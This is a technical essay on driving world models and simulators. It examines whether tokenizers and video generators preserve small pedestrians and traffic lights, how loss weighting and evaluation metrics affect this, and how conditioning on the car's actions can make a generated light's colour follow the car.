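where E is the encoder, P the predictor and a the action. Because the encoder is learned too, it can drop the leaves. It could also drop everything, since an encoder with the same output for every image makes the loss zero. Training therefore needs an additional term or mechanism that keeps the features informative.

The main objection is that the encoder may drop the lamp along with the leaves. Suppose one feature is +1 for a red lamp and −1 for a green one, and a lamp is about to come into view from behind a lorry. If the colours are equally likely, the best prediction is 0, and the expected squared error is 1. Without that feature, the error would be 0. The prediction loss alone therefore favours discarding the colour of a newly visible lamp, because it is as unpredictable as the leaves. LeCun's design includes an extra variable to represent such open outcomes,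 and its requirement that the representation stay informative discourages discarding information. But neither gives lamps priority over leaves.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can train an encoder to keep small details. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents train their policies on sequences of predicted latents, without turning them into pictures. DreamerV3 still learns its latents partly by reconstructing images, and its mean Atari score was below DIAMOND's. JEDI removed the reconstruction and roughly matched DIAMOND. Touching an enemy changes the reward or ends the game, so JEDI's training favored keeping enemies in the latents even when they were only a few pixels wide.

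Recordings of human driving have no score, so developers usually train on the driver's actions instead. In what is called the copycat problem, a network can often predict those actions from the car's past motion without using any information about the lamp.

### Planning on predicted features

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Forecasting to Planning*, first trained a driving policy to predict video, using 1,747 hours of YouTube driving footage with no record of the drivers' actions. When it drives, the policy describes the scene in words, predicts the next ten frames, and plans a path from both. Each predicted frame consists of only 28 codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192, for a total of 364 bits. The planner uses the network's features for these codes, so they don't have to be decoded into an image.

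On the NAVSIM benchmark, the policy scored 88.1 out of 100 with one front camera, the same as a leading system with several cameras and lidar. Without the forecast, it scored 87.3. On nuScenes, another benchmark built from recorded drives, forecasting lowered the plans' average collision rate from 0.13 to 0.07 per cent. But when the researchers skipped the training on YouTube video, forecasting raised the collision rate from 0.90 to 1.26 per cent.

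Changing the training loss made a much larger difference. Up to half of the codes stay the same from one frame to the next, so a network can do well by predicting that nothing changes. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to codes that do change, and the NAVSIM score rose from 80.7 to 88.1. The extra weight might help with a light that turns from green to red, but only if the change alters a code. Each code covers 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. With a 60-degree view, a lamp 20 metres away would be about 2 pixels across in that image.

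The benchmark can't show whether the codes preserve information about the traffic light, because its score combines only collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. A policy could run a red light at an empty junction without lowering its score.

*DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects a planner to the internal features of a video generator. The planner takes these features from the first denoising step, when the future frames are still mostly noise, so it never needs the finished picture. The system still set a new record on NAVSIM, which supports LeCun's view that planning doesn't require a rendered future. But the generator learned these features by training to produce detailed frames, and Xia and colleagues credit this training for the features' quality. Such training may therefore be useful even when the planner doesn't use the frames.

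LAW, an earlier planner, is closer to what LeCun proposes because it learns by predicting its own future features. It scored 84.6 in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the scores to show which prediction target is better.

Supporters of feature prediction can answer the objection about the lamp by training the network to output the colour of the relevant light as well, so that training favours features that retain it. Sudhakar and colleagues did this in *RedLight-VLA*, but their policy's plans crossed the stop line on red almost as often as before, so retaining the information does not ensure that the policy acts on it. This remedy also requires someone to specify the lamp in advance, which learned features were supposed to make unnecessary.

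### Traffic that reacts

Lou Tiancheng, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, thinks the main difficulty is simulating how other road users behave and react to the car, rather than making scenes look realistic. In an article for KrASIA, he gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car has to predict whether an oncoming driver will slow down, whether a pedestrian will step forward, and how each will respond once the car begins to move. He writes that the policy learns to drive in "an incomplete fiction" if the simulator gets those responses wrong, however good the images are.

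Lou says a training simulator needs an objective that balances safety, efficiency, comfort and cooperation with other road users, an accurate model of motion, and traffic that reacts to the car. He also points out that recordings of human drivers show only how people respond to other people. If a self-driving car behaves differently, even if it drives better, developers have to observe how people respond to it. This argument favours companies that already have cars on the road, including Pony.ai, but it is still valid.

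The problem is clearest with replayed traffic. The original OmniDreams draws other vehicles wherever its schematic puts them. If the schematic comes from a recording and the simulated car cuts into another lane, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive into it. DriveArena addresses this by updating its schematic with a separate traffic model, and GAIA-4, Wayve's successor to GAIA-3, can add reactive road users to a recorded scene.

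*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) has the world model itself predict the reactions. Researchers at NVIDIA and the South Korean university KAIST published the paper in November. From a single camera image, the model generates ordinary front-camera video and, at the same time, a schematic video from above in which vehicles are boxes with a red front and a blue rear. Two networks generate the videos and exchange information at every layer.

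The top view makes motion easier to learn because a metre has the same length everywhere in it. When the ego vehicle moves forward 1.5 metres, the whole scene shifts by about 10 pixels. In the camera image, the same movement shifts a nearby kerb much further than a distant building. The model uses the top view's uniform scale to follow a commanded path. It shifts and rotates its last generated top view along the path and uses the result as a hint about how stationary objects should appear to move. The network then predicts how everything else moves.

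| Measurement | BirdDreams | OmniDreams variant |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from commanded path, NVIDIA data | 3.83 m | 5.88 m |
| Average distance from commanded path, nuScenes | 3.42 m | 5.38 m |
| Viewers who found its traffic more realistic | 57% | 24% |
| Rejected for impossible motion | 9% | 27% |
| Rejected for unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| Rejected for missing reactions | 11% | 19% |

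BirdDreams follows commands better than the earlier model, but its average error of nearly 4 metres is still more than the width of a lane. The error is measured between positions at the same moment, so some of it may come from driving the right path at the wrong speed.

The viewer figures come from 375 comparisons by 25 people, who watched what happened when the ego vehicle left its recorded path. Both models received a map of the road but no information about how other vehicles would move. The result is good evidence that the top view makes traffic look more natural, but weaker evidence about reactions. Viewers listed faults only in the video they rejected, and they cited a missing reaction in about 46 per cent of the rejected BirdDreams videos, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected OmniDreams ones. Most of the advantage seems to come from vehicles that no longer vanish, slide or drive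 against the traffic. Viewers could also judge only whether reactions looked realistic, since no recording shows how those drivers would have responded.

The top view has clear limits for small details. It doesn't show traffic lights, so their colour has to come from the camera video, and Seo and colleagues did not measure whether the video shows it correctly. The view covers a square about 69 metres wide with the car in the centre, so it reaches about 35 metres ahead. With the braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 46 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking for a pedestrian who is still outside the square. Even inside the square, a person half a metre across covers only about 12 of the 230,400 pixels. The viewers answered questions about vehicles, not pedestrians.

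BirdDreams keeps the camera view because the schematic omits too much, so it is awkward evidence for the claim that photographic video is unnecessary.

Reactive traffic also doesn't help a policy that fails to detect the pedestrian, and it may hide the failure. If simulated pedestrians always jump back when a car fails to slow down, a policy that never detected them can finish a test without a collision. To expose the failure, a tester would need to rerun the scene with a pedestrian who keeps walking.

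Lou answers that developers need to know why a car failed before they choose a remedy. He distinguishes between perceiving the scene wrongly, forming the wrong intention, carrying out the right intention badly, and misjudging how others would respond. He lists misperception first, so he doesn't dismiss it, but developers can't diagnose it with reactive traffic alone. If a policy's planner accepts either camera images or a description of the scene, a tester could run the same encounter with each. If the car hits the pedestrian only when using the images, the fault lies in its perception or in the simulator's rendering.

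## Whether small objects survive compression and generation

A pedestrian can disappear from a generated street scene at two stages. The tokenizer may leave the person out of the latent, or the generator may lose the person while predicting later frames. Because the generator is trained only on latents, improving it will not restore distant pedestrians that the tokenizer left out.

### One pedestrian in one cell

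The pedestrian in the earlier example is 100 metres away and about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide, in an image of 960 by 448 pixels. GAIA-2 compresses each block of 32 by 32 pixels and eight frames into one cell of its latent. With three colour values per pixel, that turns

32 × 32 × 8 × 3 = 24,576 numbers

into 64. Besides the pedestrian, who fills about 6 per cent of the block, those numbers have to describe everything else in it and how it moves. Over the eight frames, someone crossing at 1.4 m/s moves about 4 pixels, roughly their own width. At a random position in the image, the figure fits inside a single block only about half the time. Otherwise two or four cells each have to encode part of a person.

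Under an unweighted squared-error loss, the pedestrian's share is

59 / 430,080 ≈ 1 / 7,300.

Suppose the person differs from the road behind by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A tokenizer that replaces the person with road adds 0.3² / 7,300, or about 0.000012, to the average squared error. An error of 0.0035 in every pixel of the image would add the same amount, and that is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A traffic-light lamp at this distance covers only about 2 pixels. Showing it as pure green instead of pure red adds as much to the average as an error of half a brightness level in every pixel. A developer who looks only at the average error would notice neither mistake.

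### Why the pedestrian may survive anyway

A pedestrian who accounts for only a small share of the loss is a low priority in training, but the loss is still lowest when the tokenizer reproduces everyone in the image. The tokenizer may omit the pedestrian if it runs short of capacity, or if training stops before it has learned details that reduce the loss so little.

Capacity may be less of a problem than the 384-fold compression suggests, because the encoder doesn't have to divide the 64 numbers evenly among the pixels, and plain road takes very little to describe. Specifying one of the 1,024 pixel positions in a block takes 10 bits, and the person's height, clothing and direction might take another 20 or 30. If we assume that each of the 64 numbers carries only 4 usable bits, the cell holds 256 bits. A person in front of a hedge or in a crowd is harder to encode, since the surroundings use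 up much more of the cell's capacity.

The choice of loss also affects whether small objects survive. GAIA-2's tokenizer loss measures pixel error and also visual similarity, by comparing the features that a vision network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. An upright edge on a smooth road can change those features far more than its pixel count suggests. Wayve later trains the decoder against a network trained to detect artificial images, but this step probably protects the pedestrian less, because an empty stretch of road also looks real.

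Developers could test whether a given tokenizer preserves small objects by passing real images of pedestrians at known distances through it, running the same detector on the originals and the reconstructions, and plotting the lost detections against distance. This test would not require generating anything.

The generator has its own loss, usually computed on latents, so a small object's share of the loss is different there. GAIA-2 has 14 by 30 latent cells per camera at each step, so the pedestrian's cell makes up 1/420 of that camera's loss for the step. The pedestrian's share of that depends on how strongly they affect the cell's 64 numbers. A tokenizer that encodes small objects prominently therefore also makes them easier for the generator to learn.

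### Giving small objects more weight

Several teams have changed the generator's loss so that the background no longer dominates it. An early example is *Vista*, a driving world model by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024). They trained Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), a general video generator, further on about 1,740 hours of driving video and added two terms to the usual loss.

The first gives more weight to places where the predicted motion is wrong. If z_i is the real latent of frame i and D_i the model's prediction, the weight is

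w_i = ‖(D_i − D_{i−1}) − (z_i − z_{i−1})‖²

and the extra loss is the sum of w_i × ‖D_i − z_i‖² over the frames. Training treats w_i as a fixed number, so the model can't lower the loss by shrinking the weight itself.

This should help with a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, but it helps with a traffic light only at the moment the light changes. Suppose one number in the latent is +1 for red and −1 for green. If the light turns green and the model keeps it red, the real change is −2 and the predicted change is 0, so the weight is 4. In the next frame neither changes, and the weight falls to 0 although the light is still wrong. A light that has the wrong colour from the start never gets extra weight. The weights are also normalised within each clip, so a passing lorry can reduce the weight given to a small lamp.

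The second term compares only fine detail. A filter F removes gradual variation, such as the shading of the sky, and keeps edges and small spots. The extra loss is the sum of ‖F(D_i) − F(z_i)‖², and the total is

L = L_diffusion + 1.0 × L_dynamics + 0.1 × L_structure.

Lamps and thin figures are mostly fine detail, so the filter removes less of them than of the sky, but this is also true of leaves and brickwork. Gao and colleagues support the motion and detail terms with example pictures but no measurements. In these pictures, a car ahead drives off instead of standing still when the motion term is used, and moving objects keep clearer outlines when the detail term is used.

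Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DualDiff+*, made the weight depend on size. Their model generates street scenes from object boxes, a road map, text and a three-dimensional grid of occupied space. Background positions have a weight of 1, and positions inside an object's box have a weight of

m = 1 + λ − λ × a / A,

where a is the object's area, A the area of the whole image, and λ is 1 by default. An object that fills half the image gets a weight of 1.5. As the object shrinks, the weight approaches 2 and can go no higher, so the distant pedestrian's share of the loss rises from one part in 7,300 to about one in 3,700 at best. A nearby car that fills a tenth of the image has a weight of 1.9. In total it still counts about 700 times as much as the pedestrian, compared with 730 times under the unweighted loss. The ball term in the *Pong* study by Lu and colleagues removed the effect of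 size altogether. To match it here, the pedestrian's weight would have to be about 7,300.

The measured gains were small. The team ran a detector trained on real images over the generated ones and measured its mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises when the detector finds labelled objects and falls when it makes false detections. The size-dependent weight raised mAP by about 0.4 points, and by 0.8 in the full model. The overlap between detected and labelled vehicle areas improved by 1.7 and 1.0 points respectively.

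These figures are averages over all labelled objects. The only evidence of a benefit for distant objects is example images, such as those of a bus and a lamp pole. The main experiments used nuScenes, whose standard detection test ignores pedestrians more than 40 metres away, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 46 metres to stop. A second test, on Waymo data, covered only objects within 30 metres. Even at that range, generated images scored 10.4, compared with 24.9 for real ones.

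Yang and Zhang (2026), in *ConsisDrive*, went further and had their model ignore the background in some training steps. They mark every latent cell that overlaps a labelled object. With probability α, a training step counts only the errors in marked cells, and otherwise it counts the whole frame. On average, an object cell then has

1 / (1 − α)

times the weight of a background cell. This is a doubling if α is 0.5 and a factor of ten if α is 0.9. Yang and Zhang keep some ordinary steps because training on objects alone could spoil the road and its markings.

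This method has the strongest measurements of the three. Removing the masked loss lowered the detection score on generated nuScenes video from 41.4 to 36.9, compared with 46.9 for real video, and raised the number of times a tracker mistook one object for another from 525 to 637. But these scores also average over objects of all sizes, and the only evidence that small pedestrians become clearer is again pictures. All marked cells count equally, so a nearby lorry, which covers more cells, still has far more total weight in the loss than a person in the distance.

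ConsisDrive also ties each object's cells to a fixed identity, which prevents one object from turning into another. When Yang and Zhang switched this off, a traffic cone became a crouching pedestrian in one example.

Neither DualDiff+ nor ConsisDrive gives extra weight to traffic lights. Both take their objects from the nuScenes labels, which cover vehicles, people and items such as cones and barriers, but not traffic lights, so the lights count as background. In ConsisDrive's masked steps, drawing a light in the wrong colour carries no penalty unless a labelled object overlaps the same cell. Extra weighting meant to keep pedestrians from disappearing could therefore make traffic lights less reliable, and developers who adopt it would need to label the lights too.

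Vista, DualDiff+ and ConsisDrive all apply their new losses to latents and leave the tokenizer unchanged. These losses can help a generator preserve a pedestrian from one frame to the next, but they can't recover a pedestrian the tokenizer has dropped. The tokenizer is more likely to drop a pedestrian at low resolution, and many of the DualDiff+ images are only 400 pixels wide. With a 60-degree field of view, a person 100 metres away would be about 6 pixels tall in such an image before the tokenizer shrinks it.

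### People who dissolve into crowds

The most direct observations of people disappearing when they appear small in the frame come from general video generators. *PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025) tested five of these models on scenes with many pedestrians. Each model generated about five seconds of video from each of 530 starting frames, which came from fixed overhead camera recordings of five public places. The same tracking software then processed the real and generated videos. The table shows the average number of people it detected per frame in three of the five places.

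| Scene | Real video | LTX-Video | HunyuanVideo | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 19.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Second busiest | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Quietest | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the busiest scene, the software found between 33 and 71 per cent fewer people in the generated videos than in the real ones. In the quietest scene, it found slightly more people in the videos from four of the five models than in the real video. The software can therefore recognise generated people well enough, and most of the shortfall occurs in crowds. The count doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the shortfall. Some people vanished, some merged with a neighbour, some became too distorted to detect, and in HunyuanVideo's clips few new people walked in to replace those who had gone.

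Appelle and Lynch noticed that such faults were worst for background figures only a few pixels in size. When the models generated crowded scenes from text alone, people far from the camera tended to turn into a "pixelated mass", while those nearby held together better. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic about cells and loss shares. However, it is an impression from watching the videos, and they did not sort people by height in pixels and count the losses in each group.

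Their results also suggest that compression alone is not to blame. They note that LTX-Video and Open-Sora compress images more heavily than the other three models, which may blur individuals in a dense crowd. But in the busiest scene, LTX-Video kept the most people and Open-Sora the fewest, and CogVideoX did almost as badly as Open-Sora with only moderate compression.

Training data may matter just as much. Wan's developers removed "crowded street scenes" from their data to get clearer motion, and HunyuanVideo's developers excluded videos with more than five people from some of their fine-tuning data. A driving company would find this gap in the data easier to fix than the limits of a tokenizer, since its own recordings include many crowded crossings.

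### Sharper images, but not steadier road users

*Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on driving video doesn't automatically teach a model to keep track of road users. The study compared SVD with Vista, which began as the same network, and with a third version that was occasionally shown everyday first-person video during its training on driving scenes. Each model continued nuScenes recordings for 2.5 seconds, with no information about what the ego vehicle would do. A segmentation model then followed every labelled person, animal and vehicle to check whether each stayed in the picture as long as it did in the real recording.

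| | SVD | Vista | Driving plus everyday video |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 20.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| FVD (lower is better) | 128.4 | 89.4 | 124.6 |
| Stayed for the right time | 63.5% | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| Vanished too early | 11.0% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Stayed too long | 25.5% | 22.9% | 24.4% |

FVD, or Fréchet Video Distance, applies the FID calculation to features of whole clips. On both measures, training on driving scenes brought the video much closer to real footage, but the share of road users who stayed in the video for the right length of time was almost unchanged. Vista kept fewer of them too long and lost more of them too early. Losing them too early is worse for a safety test, because the car has no reason to brake for a pedestrian who has vanished.

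The gaps in the table are only a few percentage points, but two other measurements show the same pattern. By the last frame, Vista had placed more road users far from their true positions than SVD had. The share of road users correctly present also fell faster during Vista's clips than during SVD's.

Chang and colleagues suggest that driving video is too regular. In nuScenes, a labelled road user moves sideways by only about 11 per cent of the image width in 2.5 seconds, and hardly at all up or down. A model can therefore produce convincing video by getting the road and the forward motion right, without learning how each person or vehicle moves. Vista did no better on recordings from its own training set than on new ones, which fits this explanation. Mixing in everyday video also reduced the number of road users that vanished early, though it lost most of the improvement in image quality.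 Training the same model on driving scenes chosen for their varied motion would be a firmer test.

The study gives no separate results for small road users. It counts a bus that fills a quarter of the image and a child at the far end of the street as one object each.

The researchers also asked people to judge clips in which the car faced a red light. Vista stopped the car in 12 per cent of them and SVD in 30 per cent, often where other cars were already waiting in front. SVD may have an advantage if it generates less camera motion. A model could draw the lamp perfectly and still fail this test, so the test doesn't show whether the lamp survived.

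*DrivingGen*, a 2026 benchmark of 14 video models, found the opposite trade-off between appearance and motion. The general models' video looked better than the driving models' but moved less realistically and broke the laws of physics. Chang and colleagues tested only one general model, SVD from 2023, so the general models' better appearance in *DrivingGen* may partly reflect progress since then. In both studies, how good a model's video looked was a poor guide to whether things in the scene moved correctly.

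### Scores that miss the wrong lamp

FID and FVD respond mainly to the background because it fills most of the picture. Both also suffer from low resolution. For FVD, Chang and colleagues followed a common procedure that shrinks clips to 224 by 224 pixels. With a 60-degree view, that would leave a pedestrian 100 metres away about one pixel wide.

In the DualDiff+ experiments, Yang and colleagues twice made a change that moved one of these scores without a matching change in how well a detector found objects.

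| Change to DualDiff+ | FID or FVD (lower is better) | Detection score, mAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger images, 432 × 768 instead of 224 × 400 | FID 10.99 → 13.16 | 13.99 → 22.13 |
| Training reward for matching real video features | FVD 306 → 220 | 13.29 → 13.32 |

Larger images made objects much easier to detect but worsened FID. A developer who chose between the two versions by FID would have picked the one with fewer recognisable cars and people. MagicDrive, an earlier generator in the same comparison, shows the same pattern.

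The reward in the second row encourages the model to match real video in the features of the video-recognition network that FVD normally uses. FVD fell by 28 per cent, so the video was more realistic by that measure, but the detection score hardly changed, which means the objects were no easier to find.

The same experiments roughly show how much is lost at each stage. Real nuScenes images scored 35.5 at full size and 23.5 after shrinking to 224 by 400 pixels. Generated images of that size scored 14.0. More than half of the total drop therefore came from the lower resolution. Some of that may be because the detector performs poorly on small images, but a driving policy could have the same weakness.

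Detection scores are closer to what a simulator needs, but an average can still hide the loss of every distant pedestrian. Suppose 3 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in a test are more than 80 metres away. If a generator erased them all, the share of pedestrians that a detector finds would fall by at most 3 percentage points, and a slight improvement for nearby people could cancel that out. Grouping the results by pedestrian height in pixels would reveal the problem. The nuScenes test can't measure the loss of traffic lights, because the dataset has no labels for them. A detection score can also count a lamp as correct when it is in the right place but the wrong colour.

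### Filtering out bad clips

Developers can also inspect generated clips one by one and discard the bad ones. In *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) built an automatic filter for videos that general models such as Sora, Pika and Veo 3 produce from a text prompt. They first watched many such videos and sorted the faults they saw, which included a cyclist whose bicycle kept disappearing, lane markings that contradicted each other, and traffic lights that were missing or unlit.

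The filter works as follows:

1. It divides a video into eight short clips and takes the middle frame of each.
2. One network finds vehicles and people, another marks the road, crossings, signs and traffic lights, and a tracker follows everything that moves.
3. A vision-language model receives the frames, the clips and enlarged crops of details such as traffic lights. It answers multiple-choice questions, including whether road users obey the signals.
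4. Fixed rules check whether vehicles keep to their lanes, cross solid lines or encroach on crossings.
5. A small model combines all this into one score between 0 and 1, trained to agree with people's ratings of video quality. Clips that score above 0.2 pass.

Xiang and colleagues found that adding unfiltered generated videos to real training data can make networks worse at detecting, tracking and outlining objects, while adding only the videos that passed the filter consistently made them better. This is good evidence that faults in generated video harm training and that an automatic filter can remove enough of them to improve the results. It is weaker evidence about lamps, because a network can improve at detecting cars even if some of the signals in its training videos are wrong.

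Enlarging the crops is a sensible way to check small details, since a lamp a few pixels wide would otherwise be almost lost in the vision-language model's input. But the filter can enlarge only what the earlier networks have found, so if a traffic light is missing, there is nothing to crop. Enlarging also won't sharpen a distant lamp that the generator has blurred. The small vision-language models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested were unreliable on distant objects even in clean images.

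Another weakness of a single combined score is that a clip with smooth motion, good lighting and one wrong signal may still score well above 0.2. That may be acceptable in a large training set for object detection, but it would make a test of whether a car stops at red worthless. For such a test, developers should reject any clip with a wrong signal, whatever its overall score. However, they can identify a wrong signal only if the request specified a colour, which a short text prompt often does not.

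A filter can also remove useful clips. Xiang and colleagues' questions about picture quality cover brightness, noise and blur, but footage of a wet road at night is normally dark, noisy and blurred. If people rate such clips as poor, the filter may learn to discard the difficult scenes that developers wanted a generator for. Comparing the weather and time of day in the accepted and rejected clips would show whether this is happening.

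## Whether the light governs the car or the car governs the light

A generated traffic light can be sharp and steady but still wrong, because its colour may depend on what the simulated car does. The decision to go can turn the light green, whereas on a real road the driver looks at the light before deciding whether to go.

In one example, Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 a speed profile in which the car starts from rest, with no video to continue. The model generated a British junction where the light changes from red and amber to green. When they asked for a car that slows to a stop, it generated a London taxi in front. The team presents both results as successes, and they are successes for making training data, because the car does something sensible for a visible reason and a policy that learns from the video can learn that reason too.

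The same behaviour is dangerous in a simulator that should penalise running a red light. Suppose a policy ignores traffic lights and sets off when it should wait. The simulator passes the planned speed to the world model, the world model generates a green light, and the test records that the car set off legally.

Current policies run red lights often enough for this to matter. In one of the three simulators used for *LaWanle*, the models Gao and colleagues scored ran between 32 and 59 per cent of the red lights they met, in a single run per model. The other two simulators could not measure this because HUGSIM has no traffic-light state and AlpaSim maps lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes.

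### What an action gives away

A world model trained on recordings learns which things occur together. Most recorded drivers obey the lights, so a car that drives on is strong evidence of a green light. Suppose green and red are equally likely beforehand, and drivers proceed on 98 per cent of greens and 1 per cent of reds. Then

p(green | proceed) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

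This is the right answer if we want to guess what a recorded driver saw. A simulator has to answer a different question, which is what the light would be if the car went regardless. Driving on does not change the light, so

p(green | do(proceed)) = 0.5.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means someone sets the action from outside, so the action no longer depends on the light.

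For a policy that always drives on, a correct simulator would show a red light at half of all junctions and record a violation at each red light. A model that has learned the first probability would show a red light at about 1 junction in 100. It would also make an overly timid policy look better than it is. By the same arithmetic, the light is red 98 per cent of the time when a car stops, so a policy that stops for no reason would nearly always appear to be stopping for a red light.

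More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the model would only learn the 0.99 figure more precisely. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* argues more generally that passive video does not fully determine the probabilities of outcomes, and that world models need interventions as well as more clips. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state that the two probabilities agree only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the model already has from the past.

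Comparing generated traffic with real traffic may not reveal the problem either, because a generator that chose each light to suit the car would also match real vehicle speeds near red and green lights. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) compares these speeds in generated and real scenes. It finds that the distributions match well and takes this as a sign that its model has learned, to some extent, to interact safely with traffic lights.

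### What the driver saw and the model did not

The error has a general form, which Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with bears. An agent walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly costs half a point, and running away earns nothing. In past experience, the agent could see which bear it had met, so it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A model that receives only the actions "visit forest, hug" therefore predicts a reward close to 1. The true average for hugging whatever appears is

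0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner that relies on this model will wrongly choose the forest, where even the best strategy averages only 0.5.

The bear is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the result. According to Rezende and colleagues, anything that the recorded decision-maker used and the model lacks can play this part. A model that generates one frame at a time, and takes each frame into account before the next action, is in a better position. It already has the light to which the driver was responding, so the action reveals little more. A model that receives a whole sequence of actions in advance has no such protection. Vista, for example, receives the car's path for the entire clip before generating any of it, so the car's speed at the end can influence the colour of the light at the beginning. (comma.ai's use of future frames can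 turn a simulated light green for a similar reason.)

The effect is weaker when the light is visible in the earlier frames. In the example, the information that the car proceeds multiplies the odds of green by 98, whatever they were before. Suppose a red light lasts 30 seconds, and the last real frame shows it red but nothing shows how long it has been red. It has about a 13 per cent chance of changing during a four-second clip. Giving the model a path that crosses the junction raises that chance to 94 per cent. But if the frames show that the light has only just turned red, the chance of a change might be 1 in 10,000, and the path would raise it only to about 1 per cent. The problem is therefore worst for lights that do not appear in the earlier frames and for lights that might be about to change.

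Generating shorter pieces should help too. People take about a second to react, so a driver's action in one quarter of a second reveals almost nothing about a change of light in that same quarter-second. OmniDreams generates video in pieces of about that length. However, this helps only if the lamp is preserved in the earlier frames the model uses as context. A human driver can read a light 100 metres away that covers less than 2 pixels of the camera image. If the tokenizer drops that lamp, the car's speed becomes the model's best remaining evidence of the light's colour. Losing this small detail can therefore reverse cause and effect, with the car's motion determining the light's colour, even if the model later draws the lamp perfectly.

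### People who always get out of the way

The same reasoning applies to pedestrians and obstacles. Recordings contain many drivers who kept going past a person at the kerb and hardly any who hit one, so a model trained on these recordings learns to predict that the person will wait if the car keeps going.

Pedestrians are harder to simulate than lights in this respect, because they do react to cars. Someone may step back because a car isn't slowing down, so part of the association between the car's motion and the pedestrian's is a real effect, but ordinary recordings do not show how large that part is. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that predictions based on the car's own plan contain an implicit assumption that others will yield, which may make a planner too aggressive.

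Planning also amplifies such errors. As Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFER*, a planner selects the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions that the world model overrates. If it compares ten plans and the pedestrian vanishes in only one prediction, that plan may well score highest.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures this optimism using 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. The researchers gave each world model one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car really followed, but no information about how other road users would move. They then checked by eye whether the generated video contained a collision. They tested Vista and GEM, which were both trained on ordinary driving, and their own model, which was trained on both ordinary driving and accident videos.

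| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Trained on accidents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 0.5 seconds before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Harmless dashcam clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Vista and GEM missed most of the crashes, and uncertainty about the future can't explain why, since a car at 50 km/h covers only 7 metres in half a second. Most often, the generated car left the path it had been given, for instance by stopping. In other videos, the car and the obstacle moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These faults accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest of the missed crashes, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. In one example, Vista made a van disappear as it was crossing the car's path.

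Failure to follow the requested path is thus a larger part of the problem than simulated pedestrians and drivers who give way. Both could result from training data without any collisions. But Vista and GEM may also have performed poorly because the dashcam footage was unfamiliar, whereas the third model had trained on other videos from the same collection. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

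The researchers also drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. At 60 moments in six trials, a world model generated videos of driving on and of braking, and a reward function chose between them. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's videos led to the right choice every time, and the accident-trained model's did so 90 per cent of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the accident-trained model's videos always led to braking, but Vista's did so only 30 per cent of the time. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance however far the van drove.

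The accident-trained model has the opposite weakness, though to a much smaller degree. It generated a crash in 4 of the 50 harmless dashcam clips and in at most 1 per cent of ordinary nuScenes clips. In a test, each invented crash would wrongly count against the driving policy. About 40 per cent of the training clips ended in a crash before the researchers rebalanced the data, so we shouldn't read the frequency of collisions in the model's videos as a real-world probability.

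### Setting the light before the car moves

For traffic lights, the most direct remedy is to decide the colour separately and give it to the world model as an input. Rezende and colleagues set out the formula behind this. If x is the action, z the state of the light and y the resulting video, then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(z) × p(y | z, x),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The simulator first draws a state from p(z) without regard to the action. It then generates the video from the state and the action together. In the earlier example, the light would be red half of the time whatever the car did.

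An engineer can set the traffic lights directly in GAIA-2, which has an input for their state, and in OmniDreams, which receives signals in its schematic. An engineer could also fix the entries for lights in SceneDiffuser++. But someone has to fill in the state every time, because GAIA-2 will infer the light from the car's speed if the input is blank.

The formula also requires recordings of every combination, including drivers going through on red. Recordings of this are rare, so the model has almost never received a red light and an accelerating car together as inputs. When both are requested, it may generate video that matches the speed but not the light. Russell and colleagues do not report how often a requested red light stays red when the car starts from rest.

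The best available evidence that an explicit input can prevail comes from tests with road users. The accident-trained model accepts boxes that specify where other road users will go. In 158 nuScenes scenes, the researchers drew new paths for a vehicle or pedestrian, some leading into the ego vehicle's path and some avoiding it. Generated vehicles moved sideways about 96 per cent as far as requested, and pedestrians about 84 per cent. A traffic light is a harder case because it is smaller and its colour does not depend on its position.

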